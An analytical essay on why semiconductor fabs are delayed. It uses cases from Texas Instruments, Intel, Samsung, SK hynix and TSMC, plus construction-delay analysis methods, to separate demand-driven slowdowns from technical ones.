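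In April 2023 Samsung cut memory production, running its existing fabs below capacity while it continued to pay for new ones. This makes sense for a company that expects the slump to end before the new fabs are ready. Samsung could afford it because it had large cash reserves and a phone business that was still making money, both of which SK hynix lacked.

Samsung's spending is good evidence that the pauses elsewhere were choices. Builders and tools were both available in South Korea in 2023. Chinese chipmakers were also buying tools in quantity. An analyst at the research firm TechInsights said that sales of wafer-fab equipment in China rose 35 percent in 2023, according to SEMI (2024), the equipment industry's trade association.

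It is less clear that Samsung gained much by carrying on. When AI demand arrived, the scarce product was HBM, and SK hynix led that market even though it had paused work on M15X for a year. Samsung had the floor space, but an early fab helps only a company with the right product to make in it, and for a long time Samsung's best HBM could not pass Nvidia's qualification tests.

### Texas Instruments' shell in Richardson

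Two older American projects went from empty shell to production. In 2003, Texas Instruments, which makes mostly analog chips, chose a site in Richardson, near Dallas, and planned to spend about $3 billion there. The company's announcement, preserved as Electronicstalk's *New TI fab is boost for lone star state* (2003), described the same shell-first approach that Intel later called Smart Capital. TI expected to break ground by the end of 2005, but even that depended on market demand.

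TI finished the building in 2006 but left it empty. Semiconductor Digest (2009) noted that early in 2007 the company decided to have outside foundries make its most advanced digital chips, which removed much of the reason for an advanced fab of its own. The financial crisis followed. TI maintained the building while it stood idle, partly because the market was weak and partly because the company had changed its mind about what to make.

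On 29 September 2009 TI announced that it would open the fab to make analog chips on 300-millimetre wafers, which nobody had done before. It cited growing customer demand. The downturn that had kept the building empty also made it cheaper to equip, because TI could buy the tools from the Virginia plant of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, for about $172 million.

Tools began moving in that October. A year later, Texas Instruments said in *TI reports financial results for 3Q10* (2010) that the first shipments would begin soon. Its finance chief, Kevin March, confirmed in the *Q4 FY2010 Earnings Call Transcript* (2011) that Richardson had ramped production in the last quarter of 2010. That was 13 to 15 months after the restart. TI had good reason to hurry, because its revenue rose 79 percent between the first quarter of 2009 and the third quarter of 2010. By the time the fab was running,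 demand had dipped again, and March said the new factories were still lightly loaded.

The published dates for Texas Instruments' Richardson fab could mislead anyone collecting lead times. The company's web page *Richardson, Texas* says the fab opened in 2009, a year before it shipped anything. CIOL traces the first move towards building it to 2004. Production began about six years later, but the shell was idle for roughly three of those years.

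### Intel's Fab 42

In February 2011, Intel announced Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, for its coming 14-nanometre process. It expected to spend more than $5 billion and finish in 2013. By January 2014, Intel had put up the building, but said it would leave it empty for the time being and use its other fabs on the same site. PC sales had fallen by about a tenth in 2013, and PC processors were most of Intel's business.

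The shell stood unfinished for three years. In February 2017 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced at the White House that the company would spend $7 billion to complete it for a 7-nanometre process, and that the work would take three to four years. Intel declared the fab fully operational in October 2020. It was making 10-nanometre chips, one generation older than the 7-nanometre chips Intel had planned.

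Equipping the empty building took about three and a half years, nearly three times as long as at Richardson. The most likely reason is that Intel's 10-nanometre technology was years late and reached volume production only in 2019, so there would have been little use in equipping the fab much sooner. From 2018 Intel could not make enough processors for its customers, so weak demand, which had first delayed Fab 42, was not holding the company back for most of this time.

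### From restart to production

These cases give some idea of how quickly an owner can finish a fab once it wants to.

| Fab | State of the site | Count starts | Production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Empty shell | Restart, September 2009 | Last quarter of 2010 | 13–15 months |
| Fab 42 | Empty shell | Restart, February 2017 | Fully operational by October 2020 | Up to 44 months |
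| Kitakami | Finished building | Completion, July 2024 | Start of operation, September 2025 | 14 months |
| Kaohsiung | Ready for tools | First tools, November 2024 | End of 2025 | About 13 months |
| M15X | Partly built | Restart, April 2024 | HBM output from 2026 | At least 20 months |

Apart from Fab 42, the sites that already had a building took 13 to 15 months, although they made very different chips in three countries. Some are better evidence than others. Kioxia was in no hurry at Kitakami, which took 14 months to start operating and at least 17 to reach meaningful output. Kaohsiung is the best guide to a leading-edge fab because TSMC wanted its 2-nanometre capacity as soon as possible. However, the Kaohsiung figure leaves out any time between finishing the cleanroom and receiving the first machine. Richardson ran an undemanding process on second-hand tools.

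An interval of this kind normally overstates the technical minimum for the remaining work, since it includes any time the owner wasted. It can also understate that minimum if the owner bought the tools before the restart. TI had already bought its tools when it announced the restart, so it did not have to wait for a toolmaker to build them. For an owner who restarts when tools are scarce, the interval should be measured from the date the tools are ordered.

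Based on M15X, construction takes an estimated two years. Adding the 13 months that Kaohsiung took to go from first tools to volume production would bring the total to a little over three years from groundbreaking. But the two stages can overlap, because an owner who wants chips quickly can start equipping one part of a fab while builders are still working on the next. SK hynix was already moving tools into M15X in October 2025, months before it opened the second cleanroom.

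## Fabs slowed because no large customer had committed

A memory maker that restarts a paused fab can sell the output to almost anyone, but a foundry cannot, so its machines may stand idle while the rest of the industry is short of chips. In July 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors that the industry faced "one of the most severe supply constraints in its history". Intel's foundry took in $5.8 billion in the quarter that had just ended, according to Tan and Zinsner's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), but only $293 million of that came from outside customers. Nearly all the rest was for Intel's own chips.

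### How a foundry and its customers wait for each other

Engineers design a chip for one particular process, and moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work. They start from a process design kit, the foundry's files describing what the process can make and how its transistors behave. Early versions of the kit are incomplete and still change. Tan called version 0.9 of the 14A kit the "Holy Grail", and Intel planned to give it to outside customers in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026). Software companies also have to adapt their design tools to the process, and in June 2026 Cadence agreed to do this for 14A. The customer orders test chips, measures them and checks the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

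A cautious customer wants to see all this before it commits, and would also like to see the foundry making someone's product in volume, which the foundry needs tools to do. Intel was waiting for orders from customers who were waiting for this proof. On Intel's *INTC Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Tan said that customers had to be able to trust Intel to deliver good wafers on time and at scale, and that Intel would add capacity "based solely on the volume commitments".

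The earlier example of a $5 billion shell that needs $15 billion of tools shows how this becomes a deadlock. Suppose the shell is finished, and demand will be high if an anchor customer comes and low otherwise. As before, the foundry should order the tools immediately only if it thinks the chance of getting that customer is above about 79 percent.

The customer also takes a risk. Suppose that moving a product to the new foundry would leave it $2 billion better off than staying with TSMC if everything works on time, but $4 billion worse off if the process fails, because it would have paid for a useless design and have too few chips to sell. It should move only if it thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds. Installing tools in the fab would raise that chance, and an order would make the foundry more confident, but neither company has enough reason to act first.

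These figures are invented, but a customer with a good supplier does have more to lose than to gain by switching. In the first quarter of 2025, TSMC had 67.6 percent of the foundry market and Samsung, in second place, had 7.7 percent, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025). A shortage makes switching more attractive. If TSMC had no wafers to spare, switching might be worth $8 billion to the customer instead of $2 billion, and the customer should then switch if the chance of success is above 33 percent. Even so, it would place its first large orders only after designing the chip.

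### Samsung's fab in Taylor

Samsung kept building memory fabs through the slump but delayed a foundry fab in Taylor, Texas, which it had planned to open in 2024 to make 4-nanometre chips. During 2024 it postponed deliveries of machines from ASML, the Dutch maker of extreme-ultraviolet equipment, because it had not signed a major customer for the site. Engadget's *Samsung's Texas chip plant is reportedly delayed due to lack of customers* attributes this to an earlier Reuters report.

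Samsung's construction arm was due to finish the building in April 2024. By March 2025 the building was 91.8 percent complete, and in May Samsung moved the deadline to the end of October. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found these figures in company filings, reported that the main problem was a lack of customers and that Samsung was in no hurry to install equipment. Contractors had left and the workforce on site was a quarter of its original size, according to a Korean report cited by Engadget. Samsung would not confirm the reason for the delay, but it makes sense for a foundry without orders to hold off installing machines in an almost finished building.

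After several delays, the planned 4-nanometre process no longer suited what customers wanted, according to Nikkei's supply-chain sources, and Samsung decided to equip the fab for 2-nanometre chips instead. If Samsung had bought all the tools on the original schedule, the fab would have been full of machines for the older process. But opening on time might have won it customers for 4-nanometre chips.

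In July 2025, weeks after Nikkei's report, Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to produce Tesla's AI6 chips through 2033, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). That averages about $2 billion a year. Samsung's investment in Taylor exceeds $17 billion, so the contract's revenue would not cover it, even before wages and materials. The contract was large enough to justify equipping the fab, but Samsung still needed other customers to make the fab profitable.

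Samsung then moved ahead, but the schedule slipped again. In February 2026 it received temporary permission to occupy 88,000 square feet of the first fab and planned to begin testing extreme-ultraviolet machines in March. By then Korea JoongAng Daily was reporting that full production would be delayed until early 2027, according to TrendForce's *Delay at Samsung’s Taylor Reportedly Slips Mass Production to 2027* (2026). Insiders mentioned problems affecting the plant's capacity without specifying them. Samsung replied that by "production start" it meant completing preparations for mass production by the end of 2026.

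Later reports differ on when production began. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, reported a start by September. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) put even trial operations in December. The first report may refer to early sample wafers and the second to a formal opening. As of 4 December 2026, Samsung planned to start operating the fab by the end of the year and reach full production in early 2027.

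The time from the Tesla contract to full production is therefore about 18 months, compared with 13 to 15 months at Richardson, Kitakami and Kaohsiung. At Taylor, the building was not quite finished, Samsung had changed the process, and Tesla's chip was not ready. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung finished designing its version of the AI5, the first Tesla chip planned for the fab, only in July 2026. If the fab had opened earlier, Samsung would have had little to make there for Tesla. The lack of a customer can explain much of the wait before July 2025, but since then Samsung and Tesla have been doing work that still had to be done.

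Samsung has now assigned all of the first fab's planned capacity and is preparing a second fab. According to *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026), Samsung asked toolmakers in August 2026 to begin safety paperwork for the second fab, months before construction was due to start. Samsung is aiming for trial production in 2029 and mass production in 2030.

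### Intel's project in Ohio

Intel announced the Ohio project in January 2022 and broke ground that September. It first expected to make chips there by the end of 2025. In 2024 it delayed production to 2027 or 2028, according to Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030*. On 28 February 2025 Intel delayed the first fab again, to 2030 or 2031, and scheduled the second for 2032.

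Naga Chandrasekaran, then head of manufacturing at Intel's foundry business, explained the last move to employees in *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), writing that Intel needed to match the start of production to its own needs and to market demand. Work would continue more slowly, and Intel could speed it up again "if customer demand warrants". Chandrasekaran did not mention any trouble with permits, builders or suppliers in the message.

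Tan slowed the work further that July. In a memo to employees, *Lip-Bu Tan* (2025), he wrote that Intel had "invested too much, too soon – without adequate demand", but could still speed up work in Ohio if it won new customers.

Intel was also short of money. Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025) listed financial concerns and the departure of Gelsinger, the previous chief executive, among the reasons for the delay. Tan said on the July 2025 call that Intel's last full year of positive adjusted free cash flow was 2021. A company with willing customers may still be unable to afford a fab, but the two problems are hard to separate because investors are more willing to finance a company with a full order book. By October 2026, with demand for its server processors soaring, Intel had raised $23 billion by selling shares (Blackwood, *Intel’s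 Q3’26 financial results*, 2026).

Labour hours are another measure of the pace. By January 2025, crews had worked 6.4 million hours on the site. The two fabs will have a combined 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, according to ENR's *Intel Delays Completion of First Ohio Plant to 2030*. That is about 1.4 times the cleanroom in Exyte's example of a large fab, which takes 30 to 40 million hours to build. By that standard, the Ohio fabs need roughly 40 to 55 million hours, and Intel had done about an eighth of the work in 28 months. Building both fabs in Exyte's usual 24 months would take about two million hours a month, but crews in Ohio had averaged 230,000.

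Early site work needs fewer people than fitting out a cleanroom, which explains part of that gap. But the site was far behind schedule for a 2025 opening well before Intel announced the 2030 date. At the end of 2024, crews had only just finished the basement level of the first fab. It is unclear from the hours how much of this early delay Intel chose.

By October 2026 the total had passed 10 million hours, according to JobsOhio's *Intel in Ohio*. If the two counts are comparable, the average since January 2025 has been roughly 170,000 hours a month, about a quarter less than before. In October 2026 crews installed the first major structural truss of the first fab. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) noted that the opening dates had not changed. Intel had spent more than $5 billion of a planned $28 billion by the end of 2025.

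In WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (August 2026), New Albany mayor Sloan Spalding also said that Intel had been open about needing customers to keep the project moving at a good pace. County commissioner Tim Bubb said that, as far as he knew, Intel had not ordered the machines, which he thought took about two years to arrive.

By August, Intel was offering bonuses for overtime on its Ohio complex (Hess, 2026, *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*). This suggests that Intel wants to move faster, but it still aimed to finish the complex by 2031, as already planned, so it may need the bonuses just to stay on schedule.

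Intel has not brought the Ohio dates forward despite a severe shortage, because it had better places to spend the money. In July 2026 it raised its capital budget for the year to more than $20 billion and said it was speeding up cleanroom work and locking in tool orders. At Fab 62 in Arizona, where the shell was already complete, Intel had begun installing tools by October and expected mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Ohio could not open that soon. If crews finished the first building in two years and Intel then needed 13 to 15 months to equip it, production would start around the beginning of 2030, so accelerating the project would now save perhaps a year.

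### Magdeburg

Intel never began building the two fabs it had planned in Magdeburg, Germany. They were to cost about €30 billion, of which the German government would pay roughly €10 billion. Intel originally intended to start construction in 2023, but it was still waiting for the European Commission to approve the subsidy. Contractors also had to remove the site's deep, fertile black soil and reuse it elsewhere before they could build. By mid-2024 these problems had delayed the planned start to 2025.

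Intel then paused the Magdeburg project in September 2024, so the soil and the subsidy no longer determined the date. By November the planned date was 2029 or 2030, and the German government had moved the money back into its general budget. In July 2025 Intel cancelled the project, along with an assembly plant in Poland. Tom's Hardware attributes the cancellations to a lack of committed demand.

A subsidy covering a third of the cost was not enough to make Intel build a fab without customers. Within a year of the cancellation Intel was short of capacity, but the Magdeburg fab would not have been ready by then. If construction had begun in 2025 and taken two to three years, the fab would have opened in 2027 or 2028. The cancellation will prove expensive if the shortage lasts that long.

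### Intel's 14A process

Intel said in its July 2025 quarterly filing that it had been "unsuccessful to date in securing any significant external foundry customers", as CRN's *Intel’s Earnings Bombshell* reported. Without such a customer for its 14A node, Intel "may pause or discontinue" that node, its successors and various factory projects, according to the filing as quoted in PC Gamer's *I do not subscribe to the belief that if you build it*. The Ohio site was among those at risk because Intel intends it for 14A and later nodes.

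The warning was partly a legal precaution, since companies have to tell investors about such risks. It may also have been a way to press customers, because those that wanted an alternative to TSMC now knew they might lose one if none of them committed. But Intel also had good reason to mean it, since abandoning the node would have saved the cost of developing it and building fabs for it.

Customers were slow to commit. In January 2026 Intel said two customers were evaluating 14A test chips. On Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Tan said he expected the first design commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. Musk said in April that Terafab would use 14A, but this was not the volume commitment Intel needed.

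Then in July 2026 Tan announced that Intel would "fully commit" to producing 14A in high volume in 2028. He cited encouraging progress with outside customers and greater demand for Intel's own products. Intel planned to begin risk production for its own chips in the second half of 2027. Volume production usually begins about a year after risk production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, so it will probably start in the second half of 2028.

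Intel had still not named a large outside customer with a firm order. It released version 0.9 of the design kit in October but identified no new high-volume 14A customer in its results that month. A customer may have committed in private. If none had, Intel relaxed the condition it had set a year earlier, probably because its server processors were selling well. Its data centre revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 78 percent higher than a year before.

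### TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto

Even TSMC, which has more customers than it can serve, can lack customers for a particular fab. In February 2024 it announced a second fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. The fab was due to open by the end of 2027 and make chips at nodes including 6 and 7 nanometres.

The start of construction slipped into 2025. Wei blamed traffic around the site, which had become so bad that TSMC wanted the local government to improve the roads first. The traffic was a real obstacle, but the delay did TSMC little harm if the company was unsure what to make there. In January 2026, with construction under way, TSMC still hadn't settled on the technology or the pace because it was waiting to learn what customers wanted.

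TSMC then settled on 3-nanometre chips, which it could not make fast enough elsewhere. As in Kaohsiung, it resolved the lack of demand by changing the product. This was easier than Samsung's change from 4 to 2 nanometres because TSMC already had a proven process and waiting buyers.

### Poor processes and missing customers

Samsung and Intel may have lacked customers because their processes were not good enough. If so, the underlying cause of the delays at Taylor and in Ohio was technical, and strong demand would not have prevented them.

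TrendForce links the weakness of Samsung's foundry business to unstable yields and lost orders, though it also mentions US restrictions on making advanced chips for China. Intel's 18A process had yield problems too. In June 2026 Intel was limiting its output of 18A processors until yields reached normal levels, which it expected in early 2027. Part of Fab 52 in Arizona was idle as a result, and more customers would not have helped, because Intel already could not make enough processors to meet demand.

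But how much a poor yield matters depends on what the chips are worth. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large AI processors. Each working processor costs about $417 to make at a yield of 80 percent and $667 at 50 percent. A customer that could choose between two foundries would prefer the better yield, but one that could get no other wafers, and could sell each processor for $20,000, would hardly notice the extra $250. It would mind getting 30 processors from each wafer instead of 48, but would still buy the wafers.

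Tesla's contract fits this reasoning, since Tesla signed while Taylor was still unfinished, well over a year before the fab was due to run its new process. A lack of interest in 4-nanometre chips had helped to keep Taylor empty, but by December 2026 Samsung's existing 4-nanometre lines were almost full. Better yields may explain part of the change, and Samsung uses some of that capacity for the bottom layer of its own HBM stacks, but the shortage probably contributed too.

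Buyers still care about yields, however. In *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (October 2026), Liang wrote that further large orders, possibly including one from Broadcom, would depend on whether Taylor achieved competitive yields and stable output. Chips ordered now will come out in a year or more, when TSMC may have more to offer. A customer also has to worry about late wafers and chips that fail after it has sold them, which can cost far more than a low yield.

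The objection therefore explains why Samsung and Intel were short of customers when TSMC was not. But the delay was not entirely technical, because a buyer desperate enough to accept a worse process would have given the foundry a reason to finish its fab. Some of the delay would have remained, because the foundry would still have had to make the process work. That work goes more slowly without large orders, since engineers improve yields by running many wafers and finding out what went wrong.

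### What breaks the deadlock

A binding long-term contract that makes the customer pay for wafers whether or not it takes them moves much of the risk from the foundry to the customer. It also shows which customers believe their own forecasts. Intel linked its higher 2026 budget to demand across all its businesses, and especially to long-term agreements it had already signed, according to Statementdog's *英特爾 (INTC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript and summary of the July earnings call.

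A prepayment is safer still for the foundry, because it does not have to go to court if the customer changes its mind. During the 2021 chip shortage, the American foundry GlobalFoundries took advance payments from customers that wanted to reserve capacity.

Suppose the foundry in the example asks for a deposit before it orders tools. The deposit counts towards the price of the wafers if the customer buys them, and the foundry keeps it if not. The table shows how certain the foundry must be that the customer will buy before it should order the tools now. It also shows how certain the foundry must be when a 35 percent tax credit on the tools is available whether it orders them now or next year.

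| Help for the foundry | Order tools now if the chance of a customer is above |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Deposit of $3 billion | 69% |
| Deposit of $5 billion | 52% |
| Tax credit of 35 percent | 43% |
| Deposit of $7 billion | Any level |

A $7 billion deposit removes the threshold because it covers the foundry's whole loss if the customer does not come. The tax credit is worth $5.25 billion and lowers the threshold more than a $5 billion deposit does, because the foundry receives the credit whether or not the customer comes. But the credit gives customers no reason to commit, while a company that has paid a deposit has a strong reason to finish its design.

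The United States offers a 35 percent tax credit, but only for fabs whose construction begins by the end of 2026. This encourages companies to break ground early, but they may still wait for customers before buying tools. The Biden administration also awarded grants of up to $6.4 billion to Samsung and up to $7.86 billion to Intel, but both companies still slowed their fabs.

In August 2025 the American government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, at $20.47 a share according to Arizona Technology Council's *Intel third quarter 2025 results* (2025). It paid with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel already expected most of this money, so the stake did little to make an empty fab more profitable.

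The government's stake in Intel may have helped in other ways. A customer that needs five years to move to a new foundry has to believe the foundry will still be in business, and a government that owns a tenth of the company is unlikely to let it fail. The stake also gave the government a financial reason to find Intel customers. In May 2026, Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* cited a Wall Street Journal report of a deal between Intel and Apple that the Trump administration had backed. Intel did not bring forward the opening in Ohio after that report.

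When chips are scarce enough, a supplier may no longer want purchase commitments or financing from its customers. Musk proposed a long-term commitment to buy Samsung's memory chips and offered to help pay for new factories, but Samsung declined both, according to a fund manager cited by EconoTimes in November 2026. Samsung could sell its memory without him, and a factory he helped finance might have tied the company to one buyer for years.

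## How to tell a demand delay from a technical one

When an owner postpones a fab, it usually gives a reason, and the reason is usually true. Investors can sue a listed company that lies to them. But many late fabs have more than one cause, and the owner can choose which to mention.

The most convenient explanation for a delay depends on the audience. Investors who fear overspending like to hear that a company is matching its fabs to demand. That explanation may lead officials who award subsidies to ask why taxpayers should support a fab that nobody needs yet, so a company would rather tell them about a shortage of trained workers, which also helps it ask for more money. A foundry's customers may dislike hearing about either weak demand, which suggests that other customers have stayed away, or technical trouble, which suggests late wafers.

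In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, blamed a delay in Arizona on a lack of skilled workers. On the same call, TSMC lowered its sales forecast and said it would tighten its capital spending. Liu also said the company was trying to get "the maximum government subsidy" for its fabs abroad. When TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab in January 2024, Liu linked the choice of technology there to customers' demand and American incentives, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*.

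A company's convenient explanation for a delay is weak evidence of the real cause. Suppose an observer thinks that labour and weak demand are equally likely causes, and that a company would blame labour 80 percent of the time if labour was the cause and 60 percent of the time if demand was. If the company does blame labour, the observer's confidence that labour was the cause should rise only from 50 to 57 percent.

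An awkward admission of weak demand is better evidence. If companies admit to weak demand 40 percent of the time when it is the cause, and only 5 percent of the time when it is not, an admission should make the observer 89 percent confident that demand was the cause. Tan's remark in 2025 that Intel had invested too much, too soon is probably weaker evidence, because a new chief executive has little to lose by criticising a predecessor's spending.

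### What outsiders can observe

The stage at which work stopped is often easy to see and can help identify the cause. Waiting is cheapest at a permitted site or a finished shell, but trouble with builders or machines can stop work at any point. An empty shell therefore suggests that the company chose to wait, while a half-finished building or a cleanroom full of unconnected tools suggests a problem with the project itself. There are exceptions both ways. SK hynix stopped M15X half-built because of the market, and Intel's Fab 42 probably stayed unfinished after 2017 because its process was not ready.

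Tool orders are a better sign of what the owner intends. A company held up only by construction has good reason to keep its place in the toolmakers' queue, so one that has ordered nothing has probably not decided to finish. A postponed delivery is harder to interpret, because a company cannot install a machine in an unfinished cleanroom, however strong the market is. In September 2023, unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC was delaying machines because of demand. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, confirmed that customers had pushed back some orders, without naming them, but pointed to reports about whether fabs in Arizona and Taiwan were ready, according to Business Day. Wennink had a reason to prefer this explanation, since late buildings would worry ASML's investors less than customers' doubts about demand.

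Cancelling tool orders or reselling tools would be stronger evidence of a demand delay, because the owner takes a loss and has to queue again if it wants tools later. But the owner may have done so because it gave up on the process the tools were meant for, rather than because demand was weak. Moving the tools to another of its fabs shows only that it had a better use for them.

It also helps to know whether the company cut spending everywhere or at one site. Bad soil or a shortage of local electricians should delay only one fab, whereas a slump or a lack of cash usually affects several. But a lack of customers can also affect a single site, as it did at Taylor while Samsung kept building memory fabs. And a process that does not work can delay every fab that was supposed to use it, which may look like a general spending cut from outside.

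Comparing a company with a rival can show whether faster work was possible, as it did for SK hynix and Samsung in 2023, but only if both face the same limits. The rival may have better contractors or an older site with trained staff, or it may have caused a shortage of electricians by hiring them itself. It may also have kept building because it had more cash, so its progress does not show that the slower company was wrong about demand.

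The most direct evidence comes when orders arrive and nothing else changes. If work then speeds up, as it did at M15X, weak demand was probably holding it back. But other things often change too. A company may solve a technical problem in the same months that its orders recover, and it may pay for overtime to meet those orders, which speeds up even work it had never slowed.

A fab project can stay slow after orders arrive even if weak demand caused the original delay. Crews may have left, tools may have become scarce, or the owner may have found a better site to invest in, as Intel did when it put Arizona ahead of Ohio.

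One budget cut can postpone tools, leave a shell empty and slow three sites at once, so an observer who counts these signs as separate evidence will be too confident.

### How construction lawyers divide the blame

When a building is late, the client and the contractor often argue about who should pay, and specialists have developed methods for settling these disputes. *Forensic Schedule Analysis* (Hoshino, Livengood and Carson, 2011) sets out recommended practice 29R-03 of AACE International, an association of cost engineers. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017) gives similar guidance, mainly for British projects.

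Both rely on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. A delay on that path delays the whole project. Other tasks have float, meaning they can slip for a while without affecting the completion date.

Suppose a simplified fab's cleanroom will be ready in month 24 and its tools will arrive in month 22, which gives the tools two months of float. If the owner postpones the tools by six months, they arrive in month 28 and the fab is four months late. But if the builders are already running six months behind, the cleanroom will not be ready until month 30, and the same postponement does not delay the fab. An outsider who read only about the postponed tools would wrongly blame them for the delay.

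The "but-for" test is a way to check whether a project would still have been late without a particular cause. Hoshino and colleagues give the example of a contractor who was slow to hire a drywall installer during a regional drywall shortage. The shortage would have made the work late even without the contractor's mistake.

Delays like these are concurrent, meaning that they overlap in time and each would have held up the project by itself. The contractor then typically gets more time but no more money, and the client collects no damages. Each side therefore has an incentive to find concurrent delays when it is losing the argument. Hoshino and colleagues describe identifying them as arguably the most contentious technical subject in the field, and Exponent's *Assessing the Costs of Concurrent Construction Delays* (2026) repeats that description 15 years later.

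Analysts disagree partly about how closely two delays have to coincide. Some require them to fall on the same day, while others accept the same reporting period, usually a month, and so find far more overlap. Anyone following a fab through quarterly results has even less precise dates.

Another dispute is about whether the order of events matters. In the Protocol's example, a contractor's own problem will delay completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after that problem arises, the client asks for a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. Some lawyers would say that both caused the delay in those two weeks. The Society of Construction Law recommends blaming only the contractor, because the building was already going to be late.

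These specialists use "pacing" more narrowly than fab owners generally do. To them, it means that one party slows its work because another delay, the "parent" delay, has made hurrying pointless. A landscaper, for instance, might send a crew away until the builders have caught up. Hoshino and colleagues judge whether a party was really pacing by asking whether the parent delay came first, whether the party could have returned to normal speed, and whether anyone recorded the decision at the time. They do not require such a record, because contractors seldom write one.

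The same questions are useful when a fab owner slows down because of the market, with the slump in place of the parent delay. The most important is whether the owner can return to normal speed. SK hynix showed that it could when it restarted M15X. Samsung probably could not have resumed full speed at once at Taylor, where most of the workforce had left, even if it had found a customer sooner.

The Protocol lists six common methods of analysis, most of which need detailed schedules that fab owners do not publish. An outsider can do a rough version of one of them, the as-planned versus as-built windows analysis. The analyst divides the project into periods between milestones, compares the planned and actual dates in each period, and looks for what caused any slippage. This way, the analyst does not have to find one cause for a project that lasted eight years.

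### When the two kinds of delay overlap

Suppose a company planned to build a fab in 36 months but took 72. It deliberately slowed the work for 24 months and had technical trouble for 20, with 8 months of overlap. The total delay was 24 + 20 − 8, or 36 months.

Without the slowdown, the fab would have taken 56 months, the planned 36 plus 20 of technical trouble. Subtracting all 24 months of slowdown from the total of 72 gives 48, which is too low because technical trouble would have held up the work in 8 of those months anyway.

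| What is removed | Time to finish | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 months | 0 |
| The slowdown only | 56 months | 16 |
| The technical trouble only | 60 months | 12 |
| Both | 36 months | 36 |

Removing one cause would shorten the 36-month delay by 16 months, and removing the other would shorten it by 12. The causes overlap in the remaining 8 months, which would be saved only if both were removed. Lawyers have to decide who is responsible for those months. A forecaster estimating how fast the company could have built the fab should keep them in the estimate, because strong demand would not have removed them.

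The answer of 56 months is right only if the technical trouble would have been the same without the slowdown. If 5 of the months outside the overlap were spent replacing crews who had left during the slowdown, the fab would have taken 51 months without it. An owner sure of its sales might also have spent more on solving the technical problems. If that had cut the technical delay from 20 months to 14, that change alone would have brought the total to 50 months, which is closer to the technical minimum.

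The slowdown can also hide a technical problem. The chip process may not have been ready until month 62, but nobody noticed because the building was finished even later. Faster construction would then have brought the opening forward only to month 62. The Protocol warns of this limitation in the but-for method, since removing one delay can shorten a project only until the next-longest chain of tasks determines the finish date.

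The original plan may also be wrong. If a realistic schedule was 40 months rather than 36, the real delay was 32 months, the overlap must have been 12, and the fab would have taken 60 months without the slowdown. Companies that announce fabs have an incentive to promise early dates, so an announced schedule is a doubtful baseline for these calculations.

### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021. It planned to spend $12 billion on a single fab for 5-nanometre chips, but in 2022 it switched to a more advanced 4-nanometre process and raised the budget to $40 billion for two fabs, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC's $40B fab construction project in Arizona expected to face additional delays* (2024). At the end of 2022, TSMC still expected the first fab to start production in 2024.

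In July 2023 Liu said production would be delayed until 2025. TSMC had started with what Liu called an "aggressive schedule" and was now installing its most advanced equipment, but it could not find enough skilled workers to install it. It was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. TechPowerUp quoted TrendForce as also blaming union protests and differences in safety regulations.

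Some evidence suggests that weak demand contributed to the Arizona fab's delay. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 12.0 million large wafers in 2023, down from 15.3 million in 2022, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). In July 2023, when an analyst asked about shortages of AI chips, Wei replied that TSMC had no problem making the wafers and was short only of advanced packaging, the later step that joins several chips together. TSMC would have lost few sales by opening the fab a few months later, and would have postponed the depreciation on a very expensive building.

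Most of the other evidence suggests a technical delay. TSMC was already installing tools, and waiting for the market at that stage is expensive. It was also paying to bring in technicians. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, stayed on schedule for late 2024 throughout the slump, so TSMC was not slowing every overseas project. Kumamoto is an imperfect comparison, though, because it makes older kinds of chips for different customers. Intel was also building in Arizona, but it had run fabs there for years, so its progress would not show how quickly a newcomer could install tools.

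The timing of the improvement is more telling. In September 2023 Liu reported "tremendous" progress at the site over the previous five months. TSMC's sales were still weak, so the work seems to have sped up before the company had any market reason to hurry.

TSMC then reached an agreement with Arizona's building unions that covered training, TrendForce reported in January 2024. By April the fab was making engineering wafers, which a company uses to test its process, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). TSMC was still forecasting volume production for the first half of 2025, but it later said the fab had entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

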